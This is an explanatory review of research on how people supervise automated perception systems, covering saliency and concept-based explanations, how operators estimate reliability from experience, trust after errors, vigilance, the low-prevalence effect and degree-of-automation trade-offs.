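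*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reports that people classified images less accurately than machines overall, but more accurately when the machines had low confidence or disagreed with one another. A system could use this difference by passing such images to a person. That would not help when the machine is confident but wrong, and it relies on the machine's confidence, rather than a person's judgment, to identify the images the machine is likely to get wrong.

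### What saliency maps show

Software might show people what a system relies on if they can't work it out from its behaviour. The most common explanation for an image classifier is a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the decision. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, and 57% of the studies used a method called Grad-CAM.

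A network passes an image through layers of filters, each of which responds to some pattern wherever it occurs. Grad-CAM takes a late layer and calculates how much the score for a label, say "person", would rise if each filter responded a little more strongly. It uses the results as weights, adds up the weighted responses at every location and discards the negative totals. This gives a coarse grid of numbers, which the software enlarges and lays over the image as a heatmap.

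A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the network's output, but not which features in that part mattered. If it highlights a track worker, the network may have responded to the human figure or only to the orange vest.

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared people who had saliency maps with people who saw the AI's output without an explanation. Müller found a benefit in 55% of these, no effect in 70% and harm in 30%. The task influenced the results more than any other factor. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another. Small and large effects also count equally, so the percentages don't show how useful the maps are on average.

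Saliency maps were most consistently useful for finding biases and bugs. People who saw them were more likely to report that a model relied on an irrelevant feature, and less likely to recommend a biased model for sale. Professional developers said in interviews that the maps helped them spot when a model focused on the wrong things. But in the same interviews, some developers found one apparent problem in a few examples and did not look for others.

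The maps gave little help to people who had to judge the image itself, which is closer to an on-board operator's task. They did not help laypeople recognise everyday objects or specialists find mines in sonar images. They usually did not help with medical images either, and in one study they led doctors to see disease in normal images. When a map highlights a sensible part of the picture, people tend to conclude that the AI is right and may then accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have questioned.

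Evidence is mixed on whether saliency maps help people predict a model's errors. Folke and colleagues found that saliency maps and example images each helped people catch an AI's errors, though the two gains did not add together when people had both. But when Shen and Huang asked online workers to guess which incorrect label a model had given a picture, workers who saw saliency maps guessed less accurately on average, in two experiments with 200 different pictures each. According to Müller's review, the maps reduced accuracy only for errors caused by similar-looking objects or misleading backgrounds. The bathroom picture suggests why. A map can highlight the bath and the tiles but not a missing curtain, so a worker may well guess "bathtub".

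Müller also found that when people had to judge the AI, the maps tended to help if the AI was wrong and to be useless or harmful if it was right. Some of that benefit could come from a change of criterion, because odd patches of colour on a map may make people more likely to expect an error whether or not there is one.

### Concept-based explanations

Twenty-five of the studies in Müller's review compared plain saliency maps with extended versions or other kinds of explanation, and the plain maps did worse in 76% of them. One alternative is a concept-based explanation, which uses other images to show what the AI has recognised. The software records how the network's units respond to the original image, or to the part that mattered most, then searches a dataset for images or pieces of images that produce a similar response. It displays a handful of these as a set. For a bird classifier, one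 set might consist of beaks with a particular shape.

The viewer has to work out what the images have in common. Features the AI used should stay the same throughout the set, while those it ignored should vary. Five images of people close to the tracks, each in a different place, would suggest that the AI uses their distance from the tracks. If all five images show the same place, the AI may be relying on the place.

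Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people draw such conclusions (XAI means explainable AI). Thirty-three participants saw 60 images of people near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous". For each image, they said whether they agreed with the verdict, then saw five concept images and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI did its job. Müller chose the concept images by hand so that they matched the original in different ways. The examples below are for a picture of someone walking on the tracks.

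| Type of explanation | Example of the concept images | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation to the tracks | People walking on, beside or away from tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

Participants rated generalisations eight points lower than precise matches, and no higher than sets in which the AI had apparently mistaken walking for standing. Müller had expected them to rate generalisations as highly as precise matches, because an AI that recognises "a person on the tracks" whatever the person is doing should cope better with new situations. In their written reasons, participants sometimes complained that a set was too imprecise but never that it was too precise. They were good at noticing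 when the AI had lost track of where the person was in relation to the rails.

The labels participants wrote for each set are more direct evidence of what they thought the AI had seen. When a set's only common feature was superficial, such as clothing, just 42% of the labels mentioned a surface feature. Some participants wrote only "person" or "man", and so missed the one thing they could have learned from the explanation.

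Agreement with the verdict affected ratings even more than the explanation did. Participants gave the AI 44 points on average when they agreed that a scene was dangerous but the explanation was irrelevant, and only 41 when they disagreed with that verdict but the explanation was precise. An assessor who rates systems this way would slightly prefer one that reaches the right verdict for an irrelevant reason, such as someone's jeans, even though it will fail when people dress differently.

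An AI that judges danger may be wrong to ignore a person's action, since someone walking towards the tracks may be in more danger than someone standing still. Müller and Klausing therefore repeated the test with an irrelevant feature, the background. They showed 59 participants 128 combinations of an image, a verdict and five concept images. Each of four features matched the original image in either all five concept images or only two or three.

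| Feature | Rating when the same in all five | Rating when varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

A participant who understood the explanations should have given higher ratings when the background varied. On average, the ratings were slightly higher when it stayed the same, but the difference was not statistically significant. Opposite preferences could cancel out in an average, so Müller and Klausing also looked at individuals. For 40 of the 59 participants, the two ratings differed by less than five points. Fourteen preferred the constant background, and only five preferred the varied one.

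The instruction video used the example of an AI that recognises dogs to warn participants that concept images can be too similar, which raises doubts about whether the AI will recognise other images. The warning seems to have had little effect. When the distance to the tracks varied, participants even gave higher ratings if the background was constant, although an AI that ignores the distance and relies on the background is a textbook case of shortcut learning.

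Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have judged whether the features in the pictures were relevant to danger, rather than how the AI had used them. If so, they would have ignored the background because they considered it irrelevant. They may also have noticed the repetition but thought it didn't matter, or wanted the AI to get at least something right. The rating scale cannot distinguish between these explanations. Asking participants whether the AI would reach the same verdict in a different place would test their understanding more directly.

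### When explanations do reveal a shortcut

Other experiments have had better results. Müller and Klausing cite four studies in which concept-based explanations helped people detect biases, including work by Achtibat and colleagues and by Colin and colleagues. In these studies, the explanation typically isolated a single feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray image. A viewer shown only a row of watermarks doesn't need medical knowledge to realise that a watermark should not affect a diagnosis.

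A railway scene is harder to divide into separate parts because danger depends on relations, such as a person's distance from the tracks and direction of movement. An image that shows those relations also shows the person's clothes, the platform and the weather. To find a background shortcut, the viewer has to follow several features across five images at once, notice that an irrelevant one keeps recurring and understand that this indicates a problem. Participants in the railway studies may have failed at any of these steps.

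The studies also gave people different tasks. In those that found a benefit, participants mostly had to say whether the AI had used a forbidden feature or predict its next answer, while the railway participants rated how well it had done its job. People who are asked about a forbidden feature are alerted that the AI may have used one. The different questions could therefore explain part of the difference in results. Measuring how much would require a study that uses the same question for both isolated features and whole scenes.

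Even with isolated features, people succeeded only partly. Müller's review describes two studies by Adebayo and colleagues in which people with saliency maps became less willing to recommend a biased model but did not reject it outright. The maps helped when the model relied on a spurious correlation, but when it had other faults, such as mislabelled training data, participants tended to ignore the maps and rely on the model's predicted labels.

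Müller and Klausing made their shortcut unusually easy to see by using exactly the same background in every image. A real system might instead rely on rural surroundings or sunny weather. The concept images would then come from different places and look reassuringly varied.

An assessor would also need to know what the rest of the dataset looks like. If 80% of its images show sunshine, five images drawn at random will all be sunny about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), whether or not the AI relies on the weather. If every image is sunny, no set of concept images from that dataset can show whether the system depends on good weather.

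## Can experience teach an operator how reliable a system is?

People who cannot work out what a system relies on might still learn from using it how often it fails. This works for frequent failures. A car that brakes for no reason every 500 km will do so about 30 times in a year of 15,000 km, so its driver will soon notice. Dangerous misses should be far rarer, and a driver who has never seen one has learned little about how rare they are.

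### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system misses each pedestrian it meets with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n pedestrians without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

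p ≈ 3 / n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. A perception system that has detected 300 pedestrians in a row may still miss up to one in 100.

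For driving, distance can take the place of trials. If a system fails once every m kilometres on average, the chance of covering d kilometres without a failure is e^(−d/m). A driver who covers 15,000 km in a year has a 74% chance of seeing no failure if the system fails every 50,000 km on average, and a 97% chance if it fails every 500,000 km. If the driver initially thought the two systems were equally likely, a year without a failure should raise the probability of having the better one only from 50% to 57%.

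By the rule of three, that year rules out only systems that fail more than once every 5,000 km on average. Ruling out the system that fails every 50,000 km would take ten years without a failure, and showing that failures are on average at least 500,000 km apart would take a hundred.

Seeing a failure is much more informative. The chance of at least one failure in the year is 26% in the worse car and 3% in the better one, so a driver who sees one should be about 90% sure of having the worse car. One failure can therefore reasonably change a driver's opinion more than thousands of uneventful kilometres do.

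This assumes that the driver notices every failure, but a car that fails to detect someone on the pavement and drives past behaves just as it would have if it had detected them. If nine in ten failures go unnoticed for this reason, a driver of the worse car has a 97% chance of noticing none all year, the same chance as a driver of the better car who notices every failure.

### How people estimate reliability

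Laboratory experiments remove these obstacles because the automated aids fail often and participants learn each time whether the aid was right. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 260 students classified ships with help from an aid. After each ship, the students saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the aid was to be right about the next one. The aid's true reliability varied between 30% and 95%, and in most conditions it changed without warning. On average, the estimates moved towards the true figure but lagged behind it and never fully reached it. They were strongly affected by the aid's most recent answer.

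Strickland and colleagues compared several models of how the students learned. The simplest of the successful ones, the delta rule, corrects the old estimate by a fraction of the latest surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. The model that fitted best overall uses two such estimates, one updated slowly and one updated quickly. In this model, people report the slow estimate unless a large gap between the two suggests that something has changed.

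In one condition, the average learning rates were 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.35 for the fast one, and people switched to the fast estimate when the gap between the two exceeded 31 percentage points. Suppose a person with those values puts the aid's reliability at 90%. One error lowers the slow estimate to 87% and the fast one to 59%, so the person answers 87%. A second error in a row lowers them to 85% and 38%, and the answer drops to 38%. If the aid is right the next time, the gap narrows to 25 points and the answer returns to 85%.

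With a learning rate of 0.03, the weight of any one experience halves after about 23 more experiences. This is sensible for an aid whose reliability keeps changing. But if drivers learn in the same way, a failure that occurs once in many thousands of encounters will have almost no weight left by the next one, and the driver's estimate will have returned to nearly 100%. Some of the students did not seem to learn at all. In the condition where reliability fell from 90% to 70% for 40 ships and then recovered, a model with no learning fit best for 47% of the students who had a clear best-fitting model.

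A perception system can also become less reliable without warning, for instance after a software update. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how large such a decline must be before people report it. Sixty participants checked phone screens for scratches with an automated aid. They first learned how reliable the aid was, then judged another 100 of its decisions and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable. Its reliability had either stayed the same or fallen by 5 or 10 percentage points.

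| After 100 decisions | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Decline at which half of participants had reported one | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |
| Share reporting a decline when there was none | 31% | 9% |
| Share reporting a decline of 5 points | 68% | 55% |

The last two rows follow from Tan and colleagues' fitted model, for a typical participant. People who started with a 90% aid were more reluctant to report a decline, but they were also better at telling a real decline from bad luck. Their d′ for a five-point decline works out at about 1.5, against 1.0 for the 75% aid. A fall from 90% to 85% raises the number of errors by half, while a fall from 75% to 70% raises it by only a fifth. Even so, nearly half of the people who started with the 90% aid missed a decline that added five errors in every hundred decisions. If a car's failure rate rose tenfold, from one every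 500,000 km to one every 50,000 km, most of its drivers would still experience no failure within a year.

### Trust after an error

Early research on trust in automation used simulated factories. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, had people run a pasteurisation plant that they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. Faults changed their trust gradually, over several trials. Together, the operators' trust, their confidence in their manual control and their individual biases explained 61% to 87% of the variation in how much they used the automation.

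Lee and Moray described the rise and fall of trust with a time-series model. In *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a report for the US Air Force on pilots' trust, Raeth and Reising (1998) explain that this model needed to go back only one trial, since adding earlier ones did not improve the fit. Older faults could still matter indirectly, by changing the level of trust carried into later trials.

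Lee also found that operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it. Experience is therefore a biased source of evidence, because a driver who trusts the car checks it less and so is less likely to notice when it fails.

People often start with high trust and lose too much of it. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students checked slides of terrain for a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. They considered the aid reliable at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised trust, but people can know why an aid errs without knowing how often it does, so the higher trust was not necessarily better calibrated. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) also notes that people often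 underestimate imperfect aids, possibly because they expect automation to be perfect and judge each error against that standard.

People's trust in a system also depends on which errors they see. Madhavan and colleagues (2006), in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, asked participants to find targets with an aid that made mistakes. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In the second, it produced either misses or false alarms, on difficult trials alone or on both kinds. Participants who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less than those who saw it fail only on difficult ones. They also disagreed with it more on difficult trials, shifted their response criterion and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects, whereas Müller's raters penalised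 misses more.

The participants seem to have assumed that the targets they found difficult were also difficult for the aid, which need not be true of a perception system. Mistaking the moon for an amber traffic light looks absurd, but it is little evidence of how well a car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead. Conversely, if a system makes only understandable mistakes, people may trust it more than its failure rate justifies.

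Trust can take a long time to recover. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an aid's failures affected trust more strongly than its correct recommendations did. In one of the ship experiments, the aid's reliability dropped for 40 ships, then returned to 90% for the remaining 80. Hutchinson and colleagues (2022), in *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability*, report that experiencing low reliability led people to give lower estimates of the aid's reliability even after it had become high again. The experience also weakened the link between people's opinion of the aid and their acceptance of its advice, so an accurate estimate would not guarantee appropriate reliance.

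General ratings of trust may respond less to changes in a system's reliability than estimates of that reliability do. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), trust did not change significantly as an aid's reliability rose for one group and fell for another. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) describes a similar experiment with immediate feedback, in which trust declined in both groups instead of following the aid's reliability. The students in the ship experiments had to state a probability after every answer, which may have made them pay more attention to the aid's record.

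### Weeks and months with partial automation

In the laboratory, frequent errors tend to make people trust an aid too little. Drivers of partially automated cars see fewer errors, and their behaviour suggests a drift in the other direction. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, followed 29 drivers who used partial automation for four weeks. In two of the three groups, drivers were more likely to be distracted or to take both hands off the wheel in the second fortnight than in the first. The third group did so often from the beginning. In an earlier four-week trial, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports no such change with adaptive cruise control alone, which leaves the steering to the driver. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an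 American research group.)

*Trust but Verify*, by the American motoring association AAA, covers six to eight weeks of driving. At first, drivers paid more attention with assistance than without it. After a few weeks, they began to relax and do other things, and the cars warned them more often to pay attention.

A driver who covers 15,000 km a year drives about 1,150 km in four weeks. If the system doesn't fail in that distance, the rule of three excludes only failure rates above about one per 380 km. The drivers therefore relaxed long before they could have had good evidence that it was safe. However, these studies recorded behaviour, not trust, and drivers may also have learned how inattentive they could be before the car warned them.

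Streetsblog's *Study drivers mostly men rely way too much on automated driving systems* (2022) reports that IIHS asked regular users whether they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, although all the cars required supervision. Among users of Cadillac's Super Cruise, 53% said yes, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. IIHS's president suggested that design and marketing may help explain the gap. The survey cannot show whether years of use made owners more confident or whether confident people chose particular cars.

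### What pooled records add

A manufacturer can collect more driving data in a year than one driver could in a lifetime. A hundred cars that each cover 15,000 km a year drive 1.5 million km together. Over that distance, a system that fails every 50,000 km would fail about 30 times and one that fails every 500,000 km about three times, so chance is very unlikely to hide the difference.

The fleet's record still has to include the failures. If drivers overlook misses that cause no harm, the record will omit them however many drivers contribute, so somebody has to compare the detections with ground truth, which is a matter of test design. A fleet average can also hide a high failure rate at night or in snow if most of the distance was driven on dry roads in daylight. If an update changes the perception software, kilometres driven before the update are weaker evidence about the new version.

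Operators could be told the pooled figure instead of relying on memory, though they may not fully accept it. In one of the ship experiments, researchers told students at the outset that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past. In the model that Strickland and colleagues fitted, the groups' average starting estimates ranged from 77% to 84%. Madhavan and colleagues recommend telling operators about an aid's specific limitations, which would help them decide where to rely on it as well as how much.

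Companies that test automated cars also count disengagements, the occasions when the automation hands back control or the test driver takes over. When the driver decides to take over, the count depends on the driver's judgement as well as on the system's errors:

interventions = H × failures + F × normal situations

Suppose a test driver, like the operator in the earlier example, catches 80% of failures (H) and intervenes needlessly in 10% of the situations the system handles correctly (F). If the system fails in 10 of 10,000 situations, the driver intervenes 1,007 times. If engineers improve the system so that it fails only once, the driver still intervenes 1,001 times. But if the company tells the driver to intervene less readily, and the criterion rises to 1.00, the count falls to about 200 even though the system has not improved.

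Real test drivers presumably intervene needlessly in far fewer than one in ten situations, but the problem remains as long as needless interventions outnumber real failures. A falling number of interventions may mean that the software has improved, drivers have come to trust it, or the company has moved its tests to easier roads. Engineers can separate some of these causes by replaying each intervention and working out what the car would have done. They can then remove needless interventions from the count, but they cannot add failures the driver didn't notice, because no intervention marks them in the record.

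## Why do trained operators miss failures of a system that usually works?

Psychologists have studied four main reasons why operators overlook failures. Attention declines during a long watch, other tasks draw it away from automation that seems to be working, people often miss things that rarely appear, and they lose track of a situation they are not controlling. Several of these affect experienced professionals as well as students.

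### Attention during a long watch

Research on the decline of attention began with radar operators in the Second World War, who watched for hours for faint, rare echoes. Norman Mackworth simulated this work in experiments published in 1948. Observers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps and had to report its rare double steps. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Since most of the loss came early, cutting a watch from four hours to two would recover little of it.

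A lower detection rate can mean that observers have lost sensitivity, or only that their criterion has shifted after a long stretch without a double step. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on people who supervise automation, concludes that people become less able to discriminate rare, unpredictable signals the longer they spend on a task, which would be a loss of sensitivity. Researchers have found a similar decline in semi-automated train operation and industrial process control.

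### Automation that seems steady

Most operators have other tasks besides watching for failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers a simple flight simulation in which they kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel, while an automated system dealt with engine faults. The system missed some faults, which the volunteers had to catch. For some volunteers the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

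Volunteers caught 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied but only 33% when it was constant. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. In another experiment, volunteers whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently whether reliability varied or not. So they could recognise a failure, but when they had other work to do they seem to have stopped looking for one. Mackworth's observers also had a single task and still got worse, perhaps because a double step is over in a moment, while an engine gauge stays out of range for several seconds.

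The automation in this simulation failed at least twice in ten minutes, far more often than any system in regular service. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore ran an experiment in 1996 in which the automation failed only once in half an hour. Fewer people noticed the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than when it came in the first ten. An experiment with a single failure measures a group's performance well but gives little information about any one participant, who has only one chance to notice it.

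Experience does not seem to protect operators against missing automation failures. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that both novices and experts become complacent and that simple practice does not overcome this. In an experiment, Metzger and Parasuraman found that a reliable automated aid helped experienced air traffic controllers detect aircraft on conflicting courses. When the aid was imperfect, the controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

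Pilots have even less chance to learn from failures. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. A pilot who flew with such a system for a career of 20,000 hours would have a 0.2% chance of experiencing a failure.

### When is it a mistake to check less?

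Neville Moray, who had worked with Lee on trust in automation, objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Because nobody can look at everything at once, a sensible operator checks each instrument as often as its risk warrants and will miss some failures that occur between checks.

A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that each check costs c, because it takes attention from something else, that failures occur at a rate λ, and that a failure does harm at a rate h until the operator notices it. If the operator checks at intervals of T, a failure goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so the cost per unit of time is

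cost = c / T + λhT / 2

This is lowest when

T = √(2c / λh)

If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. An operator who follows this rule will miss a larger share of brief failures than before, without being complacent.

The model suits an engine that slowly overheats better than a car that has overlooked a pedestrian, where the harm comes all at once. Suppose the operator has D seconds between the first sign of trouble and a collision that does harm H. Checks at intervals longer than D catch a proportion D/T of the failures, and the cost becomes

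cost = c / T + λH(1 − D/T) = λH + (c − λHD) / T

If λHD is greater than c, the operator should look at least every D seconds. If it is smaller, looking is never worth the effort. Looking at intervals longer than D seconds is never the best choice. With two seconds to react, a driver who glances up every 20 seconds would prevent only one collision in ten. The driver may also give less weight to the harm than the pedestrian would, so a rate of checking that suits the driver can be too low for everyone else.

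To tell complacency from sensible checking, researchers would have to record where operators look and compare how often they check the system with the best rate, given how often it fails and how serious the consequences are. They could also make failures more frequent or more harmful, and test whether operators increase their checking by as much as they should. The researchers would need to tell operators the failure rate, because operators who underestimate it will also check too rarely. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh counted detections, so their figure of 33% cannot show whether the volunteers were complacent in Moray's sense.

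### Targets that rarely appear

People also miss rare things when they are looking straight at the place where they might be. They are more likely to miss a target when its prevalence, the share of cases that contain it, is low. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner using an artificial baggage-screening task, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible to this effect.

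Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a much larger difference in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of searches but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. They also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so expectation may not account for the whole gap. Earlier experiments cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers are less likely to notice hazards when hazards become rare.

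*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The 95% figure comes from covert tests in which investigators tried to get weapons past the screeners, so it is a poor guide to how often screeners miss a knife that an ordinary passenger forgot they were carrying.

Part of the effect may be a change of criterion. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that low prevalence typically reduces both hits and false alarms, as a more cautious criterion would. Signal detection theory even recommends such a change to anyone who wants to be right as often as possible. If p is the prevalence, the best criterion for that purpose is

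c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

With this criterion, the operator in the earlier example, whose d′ was 2.1, catches 85% of failures when they occur in half of all cases, 50% when they occur in 10%, and only 13% when they occur in 1%. If a miss is k times worse than a needless intervention, the operator should subtract ln k from the logarithm. At a prevalence of 1%, a miss has to be 99 times worse to bring the criterion back to the midpoint. Missing a pedestrian is surely that much worse, but the operator has to keep acting on that difference through thousands of uneventful encounters.

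Haste also contributes to misses. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff report that people respond more quickly when targets are rare, and that they can often correct their misses if given the chance. That chance would help a baggage screener, who can call a bag back, but a driver cannot go back to a pedestrian they failed to notice.

A recent experiment suggests that much of the effect comes from mind wandering. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who each searched online for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task or something else.

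Dewis and colleagues reproduced the usual prevalence effect. They also found that people missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and that when a target was present, minds had wandered more often in the low-prevalence group. Adding prevalence to a statistical model that already included mind-wandering improved its predictions little. The researchers still think that prevalence has some direct effect, partly because the best models were only slightly better than the alternatives and partly because so much earlier research supports such an effect.

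The reaction times support their caution. People decided faster that there was no target when targets were rare, but more slowly when their minds had wandered. Mind wandering therefore cannot explain why people give up the search sooner when targets are rare. The researchers also did not control when minds wandered, so this may have happened when participants were tired or bored for other reasons.

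Asking people whether their minds are wandering may refocus their attention, which is one reason to look for signs of mind wandering in their eyes instead. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, also from 2026, distinguishes the eye movements of supervisors who have disengaged from those of supervisors whose vigilance has declined. Some cars already track the driver's eyes or head, though mainly to check whether the driver is facing the road.

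### Losing track of the situation

An operator who notices a failure still has to understand what is happening and take over. Psychologists call this understanding situation awareness, which includes perceiving what is there, grasping what it means and anticipating what will happen next.

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested whether automation weakens situation awareness. Their participants made decisions about car journeys, either alone or with a computerised expert system that did some or all of the deciding. When the system failed, people who had left the decisions entirely to it took longer to decide for themselves than those who had worked without it. They had perceived the information about as well but understood its meaning less well. A supervisor in a car could likewise see a pedestrian and a speed reading without realising that the car should have begun to brake.

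Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, had predicted such problems in her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation". She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but can automate only the parts they know how to. The operator must then watch the automation and take over when it can't cope. People are bad at watching something when little happens. Taking over requires practised skills and an up-to-date picture of the situation, and operators get both from doing the work that the automation now does. USENIX's *ACME*, a presentation for computer engineers, adds that automation makes a system more complex and harder to see into, so operators have more trouble learning to diagnose its faults. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to act.

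The experiments support some steps of this argument better than others. Partial automation in cars leaves the driver with those two jobs by definition. Mackworth's results support the claim about watching, although the volunteers in the flight simulation monitored well when they had nothing else to do. The experiment by Endsley and Kiris supports the claim about an up-to-date picture but does not test the claim about skills, because skills built up over years do not disappear during a laboratory session. To test that claim, researchers would have to follow drivers or pilots for months or years and measure how well they drive or fly by hand.

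### Does more automation make failures worse?

If Bainbridge was right, the more of a task automation takes over, the better operators should perform while it works and the worse they should perform when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In 2014, Onnasch led a meta-analysis of 18 studies that tested it.

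Each study compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the automation did more of a given step or took on later steps in the sequence of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each study, the meta-analysis calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and people's performance. A correlation of +1 means that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means that it always got worse.

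| What the studies measured | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | −0.24 |

These figures measure how consistently performance changed in one direction, not how much it changed, because the calculation used only the order of the results and treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. One of the zero results for breakdowns came from Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers.

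The trade-off looked much sharper in six studies comparing automation that analyses information with automation that chooses an action, where the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But only two of the six measured this, with correlations of −0.82 and −1, and both came from Onnasch and Manzey's own research group. The figure is therefore weak evidence for the lesson many researchers have drawn, that people should keep choosing the actions themselves. It gives little basis for deciding, for example, that a system that highlights pedestrians on a screen is safer to supervise than one that also brakes.

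However, Sarter and Schroeder found similar evidence in an experiment with professional pilots. The pilots flew simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft, and an aid told them either where the ice was or what to do about it. Accurate information helped, but pilots who received inaccurate information did worse than they did with no aid, especially when the aid told them what to do.

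*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) challenged the lumberjack effect. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with various degrees of automated support. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and neither their workload nor their handling of failures changed as the lumberjack effect predicts. Students took part in 14 of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis, so this result from trained crews carries some weight. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, which would make laboratory tasks an unreliable basis for predicting performance in a control room.

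Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. The support system guided crews through procedures for the plant's pressure relief system. A valve in the plant failed, but the support system kept working. More help from a working system may well make a broken valve easier to deal with. This is the most important objection for someone who supervises a perception system. The experiment resembles a test of whether drivers with partial automation can handle a burst tyre, when the question is whether they notice that the car has overlooked a pedestrian.

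They also object that the test of situation awareness asked which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They add that the experiment did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after a failure, and that only eight crews worked in each condition, which may have been too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings also suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

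Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the effect holds in real workplaces. An experiment could settle it by using professional crews and making the automation itself fail silently. The dispute has since continued over what should count as an automation failure.

### What helps

Operators can experience failures during training that they would rarely meet at work. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested such training in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that it might. The researchers recorded how much of the relevant information participants looked at before accepting a diagnosis. This measure is closer to what Moray asked for than a count of missed failures.

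Those who had seen failures checked more, but not everything, and they could still follow a wrong diagnosis. The experiment also did not test whether the effect lasts through months of fault-free work. If people discount old experiences as quickly as the students in the ship experiments did, the training would need to be repeated. None of the studies in the 2014 meta-analysis used training of this kind, so its figures describe people who were unprepared for their first failure.

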